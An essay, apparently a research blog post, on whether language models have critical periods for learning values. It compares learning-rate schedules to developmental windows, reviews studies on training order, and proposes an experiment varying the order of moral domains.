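A sensitive or critical period is a time when an experience has effects it would not have later. A young animal that can't see out of one eye for its first few months permanently loses the ability to process what that eye sees. In the Astral Codex Ten post *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, Scott Alexander compares such periods with the learning rate in AI training. The rate typically starts high, so that the model can search widely, and falls as the model approaches a good solution. Children may similarly make larger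 updates than adults, and if one of these goes wrong, their smaller updates as adults may be unable to undo it.

Alexander's example is a cousin who bit into a cherry tomato as a small child, hated the way it burst, and still refuses tomatoes in his thirties. The theory doesn't explain why some frights last and others don't. For example, Alexander once feared drowning at a beach as a child but now likes beaches as much as anyone.

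A falling learning rate also doesn't automatically favour early lessons, because early lessons leave more time for later ones to overwrite them. Suppose that a model consists of a single number *x*, and that each lesson *y*ₜ moves it part of the way towards *y*ₜ:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *η*ₜ(*y*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁)

After *n* lessons, the influence that remains from lesson *t* is

*η*ₜ(1 − *η*ₜ₊₁)(1 − *η*ₜ₊₂) … (1 − *η*ₙ)

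With a constant rate of 0.1, the last lesson has a weight of 0.1 and one twenty steps earlier has a weight of about 0.012, so recent lessons dominate. If the rate falls as 1/*t*, all *n* lessons end up with the same weight, 1/*n*. Early lessons end up with more weight than later ones only if the rate falls faster than that. At 1/*t*², the first lesson keeps about half of the total weight however long training continues. A real network has billions of weights, and lessons on unrelated subjects may barely disturb each other, so this example exaggerates the overwriting.

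Learning-rate schedules don't always have the shape Alexander describes. Minder and colleagues raised the rate from near zero over the first 3,000 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, held it constant for most of training, and lowered it steadily to zero over the final stage. The model therefore made some of its smallest updates on the very first text. The late version trained on its reflections during the final stage, when the rate averaged half its constant value. But the reflections were about ten times as dense in its data as in the early version's, which should have helped.

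So the late version may have done badly on values because its learning rate was falling toward zero, rather than because it missed an early window. Tice and colleagues reset the rate before midtraining, and the text they added late worked well. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Minder and colleagues could test this by adding the reflections late while keeping the rate constant.

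Image-recognition networks show evidence of something like a sensitive period. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), by Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto, describes networks trained first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks never fully recovered. Training on upside-down pictures for a while did no lasting damage. Early training seems to set permanently how a network handles fine visual detail, while higher-level changes remain reversible. If the comparison holds at all, values are presumably more like what the higher-level changes affect.

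In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2025), Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues delayed language models' exposure to a second language. Adults usually find a second language harder to learn than children do, but the delay didn't make learning harder for the models. The models showed a critical period only when the researchers made the weights harder to change partway through training.

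Early values also last in people because they help to select later experiences, a point emphasised in shard theory. The cousin who hates tomatoes avoids them, and so never has the pleasant meal that might change his mind. This effect is largely missing from pretraining, where a model reads the same next document whatever it has learned so far. In reinforcement learning, however, the model learns from its own answers. A model that never tries an honest answer can't be rewarded for one, so its tendencies at the start of that phase could shape everything that follows. If language models have a sensitive period for values, it may be more likely to occur at the beginning of reinforcement learning than at the beginning of pretraining.

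### Changing only the order of domains

Minder and colleagues, Tice and colleagues, and Sam and colleagues all varied when models were trained on text about good conduct, but not the order of moral domains, such as family life before trade. No published study appears to have changed only that order while keeping the training text the same, though a more thorough search might find one.

Seawell and colleagues came somewhat closer to isolating the effect of order, because they varied whether training on coding or general helpfulness followed training on compassion for animals. But they didn't test putting the compassion training last, and they trained each copy of the model on a different overall set of text.

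A direct test could train three models on the same documents about family life, trade and politics. The first would be trained on family life, then trade, then politics, and the second on trade, then family life, then politics. The third would be trained on all the documents shuffled together. Politics would come last for both staged models so that neither had an advantage from recent practice. The researchers would remove lessons about honesty from the political text, then test the models in political situations with an incentive to deceive. If the family-first and trade-first models differed consistently, the order of the earlier domains would have affected their behavior in a domain where they had not been taught honesty.

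In the toy network with ten domains, the first response to a new domain carried over the faults of the old one along with the shared value. So a family-first model might be more honest with voters but also quicker to give jobs to relatives. The researchers would need to test for both, or they could mistake the greater honesty for proof that staging works. They would also have to mix in some text from earlier domains to limit forgetting, which would make the stages less distinct.

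The experiment would take a moderate amount of computing. By Minder and colleagues' figures, three runs of each of the three models would take about 7,000 chip-hours at their smaller size and about 57,000 at their larger one. The smaller size may be too small to show an effect of domain order that a larger model could show. In their own experiments, early reflections made little difference to how the 1.7-billion-parameter model responded to the dilemmas, but a large difference for the 3-billion one.
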